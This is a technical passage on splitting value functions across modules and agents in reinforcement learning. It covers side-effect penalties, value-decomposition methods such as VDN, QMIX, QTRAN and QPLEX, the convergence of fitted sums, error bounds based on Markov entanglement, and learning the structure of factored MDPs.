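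The method depends on a good estimate of other agents' values, and those values may be on different scales. The agent may also avoid finishing its task because finishing brings a penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish the task.

### Computing the remedies module by module

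Permissions are the easiest to divide among modules. If nobody may pollute the stream, each module can rule out its own polluting actions without knowing what the others do. This doesn't work for the beam, which can hold one load but not two. Each module's plan passes the check on its own, but the two plans together break the beam. Forbidding every action that might contribute to the break would stop both cranes, even when one could safely work.

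The methods that preserve options work only if every module's state includes the relevant variable. If A's module tracks only its own machine, polluting the stream removes none of the options that module can represent, so the penalty is zero. Including the stream in each module's state solves this, but the joint penalty may still not be a sum of the modules' penalties.

For example, suppose ten modules can each break one vase, and nothing else matters. When all the vases are intact, every combination of intact and broken vases is reachable. Each break halves the number of reachable combinations, so if reachability ignores delay, the relative reachability penalty after $k$ breaks is $1-2^{-k}$. The first break adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. If each module calculated the penalty for its own vase, every break would add 0.5. The modules' penalties don't add up to the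 joint one, but they are arguably better, since the tenth vase may be worth as much as the first.

Joint harm is harder to handle. To calculate a penalty for crane A's load, its module has to compare hanging the load with doing nothing, and the result depends on what crane B does. If each module's comparison treats the other crane as idle, both penalties are zero, and both cranes may hang their loads and break the beam. If each comparison includes the other crane's load, each penalty covers the whole break, so both cranes have a reason to stop, although only one needs to. With three loaded cranes, the beam breaks even if one of them does nothing, so all three penalties are zero.

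Concern for others' returns suits modules in one respect, because the other modules already have value functions. When A could earn 2.2 by polluting the cooling water, A would have gained 0.18 and B would have lost 2.79. If A's module added B's value to its own, and B's value function included the stream, A would keep its filter. The same change would protect the trout farm. But polluting the village's swimming water lowers no module's value, so the added term would be the same with or without the filter. To protect the village, someone would have to add the villagers as agents and estimate what the stream is worth to them.

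## Fitting a sum to a problem that is not additive

In most of the examples so far, each module has had its own reward. But a group of robots often has only one reward for the whole team, and nobody knows how much each robot contributed to it. A popular family of methods handles this by fitting a sum, with one term per agent, to the team's Q-function, which is possible even when the Q-function is not a sum.

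### Value-decomposition networks

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, give each agent a neural network that takes the agent's own observations $h_i$ and outputs a value $\tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each of its actions. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared error

$$\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_i\tilde Q_i(h_i',a_i')-\sum_i\tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big]^2$$

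where $r$ is the team reward. This is ordinary Q-learning applied to the sum. Each agent controls its own action, so every agent can maximise its own term and the team then also maximises the sum. After training, the agents can therefore act without a central arbitrator.

Sunehag and colleagues tested nine designs on seven two-player maze tasks. Designs with a learned sum clearly outperformed both a single learner for the joint action and agents that each learned from the team reward alone. The single learner often ended up with one "lazy" agent. Once one agent had a useful policy, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so the second agent learned to do nothing. Separate learners struggled because they received rewards for things their teammates did out of sight.

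Each of Russell and Zimdars' modules learns from a specified reward, but Sunehag and colleagues don't require the terms in their sum to be Q-values for any particular reward.

### The three-by-three game

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-step game to show how the sum can go wrong. Two modules each choose among three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The mixed difference between the first action and any other is $8+12+12+0=32$, so every sum is off by at least $32/4=8$ for some pair of actions.

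Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the sum with the smallest squared error. If all $n$ modules see the full state $s$ and chose their actions independently when the data were collected, then

$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a_i]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s]+w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s)=0$$

Here $y$ is the target, which in this game is the payoff. A module's value for an action is the average payoff when that module took the action, minus a share of the overall average. The $w_i$ are arbitrary amounts that cancel in the sum.

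With uniformly random actions, the first action averages a payoff of $(8-12-12)/3=-5.33$, each of the others averages −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The fitted value of the best joint action is therefore $-5.33-5.33+4.44=-6.2$, while the joint actions worth 0 get −3.6. Both modules avoid the first action, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. Son and colleagues' trained network gave similar values after 20,000 random steps, with −5.4 for the best joint action and between −3.6 and −3.0 for those worth 0.

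The averages depend on how often the other module took the first action. If each module takes it with probability $p$, the first action's average payoff is $20p-12$, compared with $-12p$ for the other actions. The first action looks better when $p$ is above 3/8. Uniform data have $p=1/3$, slightly below that threshold, so the first action looks worse.

| Chance of the first action in the data | Fit if both choose it (true value 8) | Fit if one does (−12) | Fit if neither does (0) | Resulting choice |
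|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17.9 | −9.1 | −0.3 | neither |
| 1/3 | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | neither |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.0 | −8.0 | both |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | −9.1 | −25.9 | both |

A team that collects its own data can therefore get stuck in the behavior it starts with. Suppose the modules follow their fitted values but act at random 10% of the time. If both currently avoid the first action, each takes it in only 3% of steps, and the next fit makes it look even worse. If both currently choose it, each takes it in 93% of steps, and the next fit favors it again.

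### Matching the best actions

A team only needs the right joint choice, which requires less than an accurate sum. Son and colleagues call the requirement individual-global-max (IGM). The joint action with the highest joint value must be the one that results when each module picks its own highest-valued action:

$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a)=\big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(s,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(s,a_n)\big)$$

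(If modules see only part of the state, each $Q_i$ uses only what module $i$ has observed.) *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) specifies that the resulting action is optimal with respect to the learned joint value, so a wrong joint value can still produce a wrong choice.

A sum always satisfies IGM, and so does any function that never falls when one module's value rises. QMIX (Rashid et al., 2018) combines the modules' values with a neural network that is monotonic in this sense. It can represent the reward for two locked doors exactly, for example by taking the lower of two values, although no sum can. But if locking a door subtracts 0.4 from the reward, locking is better than leaving the door open only when the other door is locked. A monotonic function can't represent this dependence, because it ranks a module's actions in the same order whatever the other modules do.

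In the three-by-three game, Son and colleagues' QMIX network gave about −8 to every joint action that includes the first action and about 0 to the rest, so it also chose wrongly. They attribute this to the monotonic constraint, but another monotonic function fits the uniform data better and leads to the right choice. It gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to everything else, with a total squared error of 288 instead of 320. So training stopped at a poorer fit than the constraint allowed. But the margin is small. If the reward for the best joint action were 6 instead of 8, a fit that leads to the wrong choice would have the smaller error, 259 compared with 288.

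QTRAN learns the joint value $Q$ with a separate, unrestricted network. It then trains a sum to equal $Q$ at the modules' own best actions $\bar a$ and to be at least as large as $Q$ everywhere else. When the modules see the full state, this is enough for IGM, because for any joint action $a$

$$Q(a)\ \le\ \sum_i Q_i(a_i)\ \le\ \sum_i Q_i(\bar a_i)\ =\ Q(\bar a)$$

In the game, QTRAN found the best joint action. Son and colleagues also tested it on a grid where predators receive a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty if one catches it alone. With four predators and the higher penalties, agents trained with a plain sum or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN also failed to reach a positive reward at the highest penalty, while a version with a stricter condition kept improving.

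QTRAN only penalises violations of its conditions during training, so the trained networks may not satisfy IGM exactly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that QTRAN's proofs don't show that it can represent every function that satisfies IGM. QPLEX instead builds IGM into the network. It starts from the value of the modules' preferred joint action and, for any other joint action, adds a term that can lower this value but not raise it.

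### What the separate values mean

IGM is a weak condition when every module sees the full state. If there is a single best joint action, we can satisfy IGM by giving each module a value of 1 for its part of that action and 0 for anything else, however strongly the modules interact. Satisfying IGM is therefore not evidence that the problem separates.

The modules' values may also be a poor guide to the consequences of their actions. In Son and colleagues' results, QTRAN's sum is about 6.1 for one joint action that pairs the first action with the second, but the true value is −12. One module's values are 4.16 for the first action and 2.29 for each of the others. If its partner breaks down and always plays the second action, the module should switch from the first action to get 0 instead of −12, but the first action still has the highest value in that module.

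The $w_i(s)$ in Wang and colleagues' formula are arbitrary, so the levels of the values don't show which module contributes more either. The split can still be informative in favourable cases. In a game called Fetch, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) obtained terms that roughly matched each agent's rewarding events (*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*).

Ties for the best combination of actions cause a further difficulty. In the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two agents each choose between two actions and earn a reward only if their choices differ. For both winning combinations to be best, each agent would have to value its two actions equally, but then the losing combinations would tie with the winning ones, so no method that satisfies IGM can represent this payoff. The paper proves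 that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, converge in this game.

### Convergence and divergence

In longer problems, each fit becomes part of the target for the next, so errors can build up. Suppose two modules each choose "continue" or "stop". If both choose stop, the run ends with no reward. Otherwise the team earns 1 and moves to the next step. At $\gamma=0.9$, always continuing is worth 10.

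Let $V$ be the current estimate. The target is $Y=1+0.9V$ for three of the four joint actions and 0 for the fourth. With uniform data, the average target is $Y$ for a module that continues and $0.75Y$ overall, so the fitted value of both continuing is $2Y-0.75Y=1.25Y$. The new estimate is then

$$1.25\,(1+0.9V)=1.25+1.125V$$

Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 22.5 after ten passes and about 3,600 after fifty. The modules still choose correctly here, although their values are badly wrong. The estimate grows without limit whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Wang and colleagues use a two-state example with the same threshold to prove that a fitted sum can diverge from any starting point.

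Using data from the team's own behaviour helps. If each module has a 5% chance of stopping and otherwise continues, the factor of 1.25 falls to 1.0025 and the estimate settles at 10.26. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, when random exploration is low enough, at least one stable set of values gives the optimal policy. Other stable values may give a bad policy, as the three-by-three game shows.

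They also prove that a method which can represent every function satisfying IGM converges to the optimal values from any starting point, if the data cover all joint actions and each agent's observations reveal the full state. The proof works because such a method is not restricted to a sum, so it can fit every target exactly, as an undivided table would. On nine maps of the combat game StarCraft II, with all methods trained on fixed recordings, QTRAN and QPLEX did well and the plain sum did poorly.

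Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a class of "decomposable games" in which value decomposition is valid, and prove that repeated fitting leads to an optimal Q-function there. The Bellman equation shows what such a class requires. If every module sees the full state, the Q-function is a sum over actions for any values of the next states when

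$$R(s,a)=\sum_i R_i(s,a_i), \qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i F_i(s'\mid s,a_i)$$

The second condition holds, for example, if a coin toss decides which module's action takes effect. The transition probabilities are then a sum, whereas independent dynamics make them a product, and the state isn't split between modules. With independent dynamics, the value of the next state must also be a sum, which the separation argument guarantees if the rewards are additive too. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) shows that some problems that require cooperation also have additive Q-functions.

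Dou and colleagues report that, for games outside their class, the estimates can still converge to the optimum when each pass projects them onto the set of sums. This must depend on further conditions, because each pass in the continue-or-stop example also projects the estimates onto that set.

### When factorisation helps

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies where training settles. It calls a joint action a stable point if a team that prefers the action still prefers it after the values are fitted again. QPLEX can have several bad stable points, so it may stay stuck on a poor joint action. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that every fit finds the best function in the whole class, because training by small gradient steps may not find it.

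Their remedy is to fit the values in several rounds. After the first round, the target is the improvement over the previous round's choice, with negative amounts set to zero. In the three-by-three game, if the first round chooses a joint action worth 0, the second round's target is 8 for the best joint action and 0 for everything else. Without the −12s, even a plain sum leads to the right choice. The method needs a good separate estimate of the joint value, since this determines the improvements.

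In their tests with eight predators, all methods did well when there was no penalty for a failed solo capture. At a penalty of 5, the existing methods avoided capturing and scored about zero, while the new method still did well. The new method had more trouble in a one-step game with five agents and eight actions each, where only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had a positive payoff.

Simple monotonic methods, by contrast, suit StarCraft because one agent's action in a single step has little effect on the overall result. Tao and colleagues' own method was among the best in six of their scenarios, QMIX in three and QPLEX in only one, so a richer combination does not guarantee better results.

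Another approach is to include the interactions in the sum. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) sums functions of pairs of agents and finds the best joint action by dynamic programming. This can represent values that no monotonic combination of single-agent values can, and it outperformed a plain sum and QMIX in a new task with many agents. In the three-by-three game, one pairwise function is the whole payoff table. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a known graph of interactions to count, for each agent, only the rewards it can influence. According to the paper, these local values may diverge on large graphs, so it proposes an alternative that remains well-defined.

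### Splitting values to diagnose an agent

A split can also be useful without making the problem smaller. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits the value by known parts of the reward, such as progress and falling for a walking robot. Each part of the value is an estimate for the policy the agent follows, so designers can compare it with the reward the agent later receives. They can't do this for the terms of a fitted team value.

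The paper also measures how much each part affects the agent's decisions. For continuous actions, the influence of part $i$ is proportional to

$$\big\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\|$$

where $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without part $i$ and $\nabla_a$ is the direction and rate at which the value rises as the action changes. The difference is just the slope of part $i$, times its weight. A part worth 100 whatever the agent does has no influence, while a small part that depends strongly on the action may have a lot.

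In one demonstration, a simulated spacecraft had learned to land, but its predictions for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator gives this reward only after many steps, during which the agent's observations don't change. Adding a timer to the observations clearly improved the predictions. In another demonstration, a two-legged robot on an obstacle course stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for progress, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration. Gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 led to much more forward movement early on. Both agents eventually learned good policies without these changes, so the demonstrations are stronger evidence of easier diagnosis than of better final results.

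Learning several values is harder than learning one. The simplest split learner did significantly worse than the undivided learner over eight simulated tasks. Part of the problem was how it combined its estimates. The learner keeps two estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating, but it chose the lower number separately for each part. If one estimate gives two parts values of 5 and 1, and the other gives them 2 and 5, the totals are 6 and 7, but the lower numbers add up to only 3. Taking every part from the estimate with the lower total fixed this. With a further change to balance the training of the parts, the split learner did slightly better overall than the undivided one.

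The predictions apply only to the current policy. A designer can recompute the total for new weights, but the parts don't show what the agent would do after retraining with those weights.

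## Measuring how nearly a problem separates

Few real problems meet the conditions for an exact split, so a designer would like to know how large the error could be before adding up the modules' values. Chen and Peng bound this error using Markov entanglement, a measure of how far a system's transitions are from ones that allow an exact split.

### Distance from the nearest separable system

Let $P^\pi$ be the joint transition matrix over state-action pairs under a policy $\pi$. A separable matrix is a combination of independent systems, and any additive reward then has a Q-function that splits exactly. The entanglement of $P^\pi$ is its distance $d$ from the closest separable matrix:

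$$E(P^\pi)=\min_{P\ \text{separable}} d(P^\pi,P)$$

The distances in the paper are all based on total variation. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{z}|p(z)-q(z)|$$

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. If a machine fails with probability 0.1 under $p$ and 0.5 under $q$, the distance is 0.4. The simplest way to compare two transition matrices is to take the largest distance over all current states and actions.

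That version compares joint outcomes, including correlations between modules that make no difference to an additive value. The agent-wise version compares only one module's next state and action. With $x$ for the state and action of module A, and $y$ for those of module B,

$$E_A=\min_{P_A}\ \max_{x,y}\ D\big(P^\pi(x'\mid x,y),\,P_A(x'\mid x)\big)$$

$E_A$ is the largest error of the best model of A that ignores B. It is never larger than the joint version.

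A maximum over all situations can be too strict, because one rare situation may determine it. The frequency-weighted version instead takes an average, weighting each situation by how often it occurs in the long run under $\pi$.

For example, suppose again that machine A fails with probability 0.1 per step if machine B is up and 0.5 if B is down, and that B is up in a random 90% of steps. This time, a repairer restores a broken A with probability 0.5 per step, so A is up 78% of the time. The model with the smallest maximum error uses a failure rate of 0.3, which is off by 0.2 whether B is up or down, so $E_A=0.2$. For the weighted version, the best rate is 0.1, which is exact when B is up and off by 0.4 when B is down. B is down in 10% of the steps when A is up, so $E_A=0.4\times0.1\times0.78=0.031$.

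### The error bound

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the largest absolute rewards of the two modules. Chen and Peng prove that the sum of the separately learned Q-functions differs from the true Q-function by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\,(E_A r_A+E_B r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With the maximum version of $E$, this limits the error in every state, and with the weighted version it limits the average error, weighted by how often each state and action occurs. For more than two modules, the numerator has one term per module.

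The proof compares the true system with the best separate model, and then that model with the one the module learns. The two models can differ, because A's module would learn the average failure rate of 0.14 rather than 0.3 or 0.1. Each comparison contributes half of the bound.

If both modules have rewards of at most 1 and the same entanglement, the bound gives:

| Discount factor | Entanglement of each module | Error bound | Greatest possible value |
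|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 72 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 792 | 200 |

Only the bound in the first row is informative. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from all of them halves the bound without changing the error, but the other two rows are still uninformative. The bound is $4\gamma E/(1-\gamma)$ as a share of the greatest possible value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of that value would require an entanglement below 0.00028 at $\gamma=0.9$ and below 0.000025 at $\gamma=0.99$.

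The actual error can be far smaller. If machine A earns 1 per step while up and $\gamma=0.9$, its module learns a value of 8.14 for a working machine. The true value is 8.19 when B is up and 7.66 when B is down.

| Version | $E_A$ | Error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 0.2 | 72 | 0.48 |
| frequency-weighted | 0.031 | 11.3 | 0.07 |

The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every wrong prediction puts the best possible future in place of the worst, or the reverse. Here A loses only 1.48 when the machine fails, because the repairer soon restores it.

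A designer who has already learned $Q_A$ can use this fact. The error in A's value is a discounted sum of one-step errors, and each of these is at most $\gamma$ times the error in the probabilities times the range of $Q_A$. So if $d_A$ is the largest total variation distance between A's true and learned transitions, the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d_A\,\big(\max Q_A-\min Q_A\big)$$

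For machine A, $d_A$ is $0.5-0.14=0.36$, and the bound falls from 72 to 4.8.

The error is therefore small whenever entanglement is low compared with $1-\gamma$. It may also be small when entanglement is high, which is why Chen and Peng describe the measure as a conservative test.

The weighted bound also extends to rewards that are not additive. If the closest sum fits the reward with an average absolute error of $e$, the bound on the value grows by $e/(1-\gamma)$. For the two doors, with all four states equally frequent, $e$ is 0.25. At $\gamma=0.9$ this adds 2.5 to the bound, a quarter of the maximum possible return.

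### Estimating entanglement from a sample

Listing every joint state is impossible in a large system, but the weighted version is an average, so one can estimate it from a simulated run. With states $s^t$ and actions $a^t$ at steps $t=1,\dots,T$, the estimate is

$$\min_{P_A}\ \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x'}\Big|P^\pi(x'\mid s^t,a^t)-P_A(x'\mid x^t)\Big|$$

where $x^t$ is A's part of $(s^t,a^t)$. The problem is convex and separates into one small problem for each of A's own state-action pairs, so it is easy to solve.

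The formula requires the true one-step probabilities, from a known model or a simulator, and recorded outcomes can't replace them. Suppose A's next state is decided by a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with B. If we treated each observed outcome as having had probability 1, the best $P_A$ would be off by 0.5 at every step, and the estimate would be 0.5 instead of zero. A short run can also make the estimate too low. If each of A's state-action pairs occurs only once, $P_A$ can match every step perfectly, and the estimate is zero however strong the link between A and B.

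In a weakly coupled problem, other modules can affect a module only through the choice of its action, so it is enough to compare policies:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a_A}\Big|\pi(a_A\mid s^t)-\pi_A(a_A\mid s_A^t)\Big|$$

This requires no transition probabilities, and it works for any kind of limit on the joint actions, as long as the transitions are local.

Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide which of two machines, A and B, to run when both work, and runs the working one when the other is broken. In 100 recorded steps with A working, B was working in 80 and broken in 20. The best rule based on A's state alone is to run A with probability 0.5. The operator always runs A when B is broken, so the rule is off by 0.5 in 20 of the 100 steps, and the estimate is 0.1.

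Rare situations remain a problem for both formulas. If two robots interact strongly in one step out of 1,000, a run of 1,000 independent steps has a 37% chance of missing the interaction. Even a perfectly estimated weighted measure can be small when the error in those rare steps is large, since an error of 20 in 0.1% of steps adds only 0.02 to the average.

### Index policies with many arms

Chen and Peng apply the measure to restless bandits with $N$ identical arms, where an index policy activates a fixed share of the arms in order of priority. They prove that each arm's weighted entanglement is at most $C/\sqrt N$ for some constant $C$. Adding up the errors of the $N$ arms gives a bound on the total error that grows as $\sqrt N$. Since the total value normally grows in proportion to $N$, the bound on the relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

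Their simulation shows why this happens. Each arm has four states, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle. At every step an arm stays where it is with probability ½. Otherwise it moves forward one state if active and back one if idle. The reward is 1 in state 3, −1 in state 0, and 0 in the other two. The policy activates a fifth of the arms, giving priority to arms in state 2, then 1, 0 and 3.

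With very many arms, these rules lead to a stable mix with 35% of the arms in state 2. An arm in state 2 is then active with probability $0.2/0.35=0.57$, and arms in other states are always idle. Each arm's chance of activation depends only on its own state, so the arms behave independently. With fewer arms, the mix fluctuates. If 40% of the arms happen to be in state 2, each of them is active with probability 0.5 instead. The entanglement comes from these fluctuations, which shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

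The proof requires two conditions that also appear in work on the optimality of index policies. The first is non-degeneracy, which holds in the simulation because the limiting policy activates only some of the arms in state 2. The second is a uniform version of the global attractor property, which means that for any given distance, the same number of steps is enough to bring the expected mix within that distance of its limit from every starting point.

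The largest simulation had 1,800 arms and so more than $10^{1000}$ joint states. Chen and Peng ran each system for $6N$ steps and used the last $5N$, or 9,000 steps for the largest. The estimated entanglement and the error followed the predicted rates, and the relative error was never more than 3%. With 900 arms, the entanglement estimate settled in fewer than $N$ steps and the error within $3N$. (The local values in the error test were averages over ten training runs, so they used more data than one run provides.)

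These results are encouraging for large fleets, but the simulation used a discount factor of only 0.5. The multiplier $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is then 8, compared with 360 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 39,600 at $\gamma=0.99$, so we can conclude little from the simulation about problems with long horizons. The theorem guarantees that the sum accurately estimates an index policy's value, even when the policy performs poorly because its priorities are badly chosen.

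### Changes of policy and missing variables

The measure applies only to the policy it was computed for. It is zero if the operator always tosses a coin, but positive under the better policy of running the other machine whenever one is broken. Anyone who uses the modules' values to improve a policy therefore has to measure again after each improvement.

The result also depends on which variables the modules record. For the two solar panels that share weather, the measured entanglement is positive unless both modules record the weather. Chen and Peng give a version of the measure for shared signals, such as the current order on a ride-hailing platform. In that version, every module's Q-function takes the signal as an extra input.

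Leaving out a variable can also make the entanglement too low to be useful as a safety check. For the machines beside the village stream, the entanglement is exactly zero whether or not they leak oil.

### Learning which variables are linked

Entanglement measures how strongly a module depends on the rest of the system, but it does not identify the variables responsible. Finding them requires learning each variable's parents from data. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gave the first algorithm that does this while limiting regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy.

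Their method starts with every possible set of $m$ parents for a variable and eliminates the sets that don't fit the data. If a set contains all the true parents, adding more variables should not change the predictions by more than chance would explain. Suppose a candidate set for a computer in the ring consists of its own status and that of a computer on the far side. Adding the upstream neighbour's status changes the predicted chance of staying up from a single average to 0.95 or 0.475, depending on that status, so the algorithm eliminates the set.

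With high probability, the true set always survives. Wrong sets may survive too, but only if their predictions are close to the true set's on the data so far. The algorithm then plans optimistically, using whichever surviving sets and plausible probabilities give the highest predicted reward. If they are wrong, acting on them produces the data that eliminates them.

This relies on several assumptions:

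- The learner observes the right variables, and each component of the reward separately.
- It knows an upper limit $m$ on the number of parents.
- Given the current state and action, the variables' next values are independent.
- It can reach every state from every other state in a finite expected time.
- It has access to a planner that can solve factored problems.

The assumption that every state remains reachable rules out permanent damage, such as a machine that nobody can repair or a stream that stays polluted. A learner that must try actions to find out what they affect is least suited to these cases.

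Not knowing the structure also weakens the guarantee. In the worst case, the regret bound is larger than an earlier bound for known structure by a factor of $\binom{n}{m}\sqrt L$, where $n$ is the number of state and action variables, $m$ is the number of parents each variable has, and $L$ is the number of value combinations that a parent set can have. With 20 two-valued variables and three parents each, the factor is $1{,}140\times\sqrt8$, or about 3,200. Because the bound grows as the square root of the number of steps, guaranteeing the same average loss would take about ten million times as many steps. Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether the factor $\binom{n}{m}$ is necessary.

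In their experiment, the algorithm did much better than this suggests. On a ring of four servers, it eliminated the wrong parent sets and had about the same regret as an algorithm that knew the structure, and much less than one that ignored it. But four servers have only 16 joint states, so the experiment tests the principle more than its use at scale.

Other recent methods start from a given structure. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) bounds the data needed to estimate the probabilities once the parents are fixed. With two values per variable, each additional parent multiplies the bound's main term by eight. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also estimates the probabilities within a factored model, and gives a lower bound on the resulting policy's performance for any number of samples.

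*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) allows the factorisation to be slightly wrong. For exact factorisations, it cites results in which the amount of data needed grows with the sum of the sizes of the parts instead of the number of joint states and actions.

No method can detect a link between machines A and B if the data lack the cases that would reveal it, for instance because an operator always idled A when B was down. Weak links are also hard to distinguish from chance. If B's state changes A's failure rate from 0.10 to 0.11, it takes about 7,500 observations with B in each state before the difference is twice its standard error.

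### Weak links and long horizons

Whether one can ignore such a weak link depends on how far ahead one needs to look. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, called a system nearly decomposable if its variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Such a system behaves like a set of independent groups in the short run and like a small aggregate system, with one variable per group, in the long run.

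Suppose two well-insulated flats have two rooms each. Every hour, the temperature difference between the rooms of each flat halves, and heat passing between the flats moves each flat's average temperature 1% of the way towards the other's. The rooms of the first flat start at 30 and 20 degrees, and both rooms of the second start at 10.

After five hours, the first flat's rooms are only 0.3 degrees apart and average 24.3 degrees. A model that treated the flats separately would predict 25, which is close. After 100 hours, the flats average 18.5 and 16.5 degrees, but that model would still predict 25 and 10. By then the rooms within each flat no longer differ in temperature, so the two averages describe the whole system.

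The discount factor determines how much this matters to a reinforcement learner. Suppose the reward is the first flat's average temperature in each hour:

| Discount factor | Value if the flats were separate | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 239 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 2,002 | 25% |
| 0.999 | 25,000 | 17,857 | 40% |

The thermal link between the flats is the same in all three rows. At $\gamma=0.9$, rewards more than a few dozen hours away hardly count, and the flats exchange little heat before then. At $\gamma=0.999$, most of the value comes from rewards received after the temperatures have evened out. Chen and Peng's bound behaves similarly, since it depends on the size of the entanglement relative to $1-\gamma$.

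Simon and Ando's result also suggests a compromise between separate modules and a joint model. Each module could keep its own detailed state and add one summary variable for each of the other groups, such as the other flat's average temperature. This works only if each group settles internally much faster than the groups affect each other. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to how strongly each group is coupled internally. If someone sealed the door between the first flat's rooms, the rooms might exchange heat with the neighbours as fast as with each other, and one average would no longer describe the flat.
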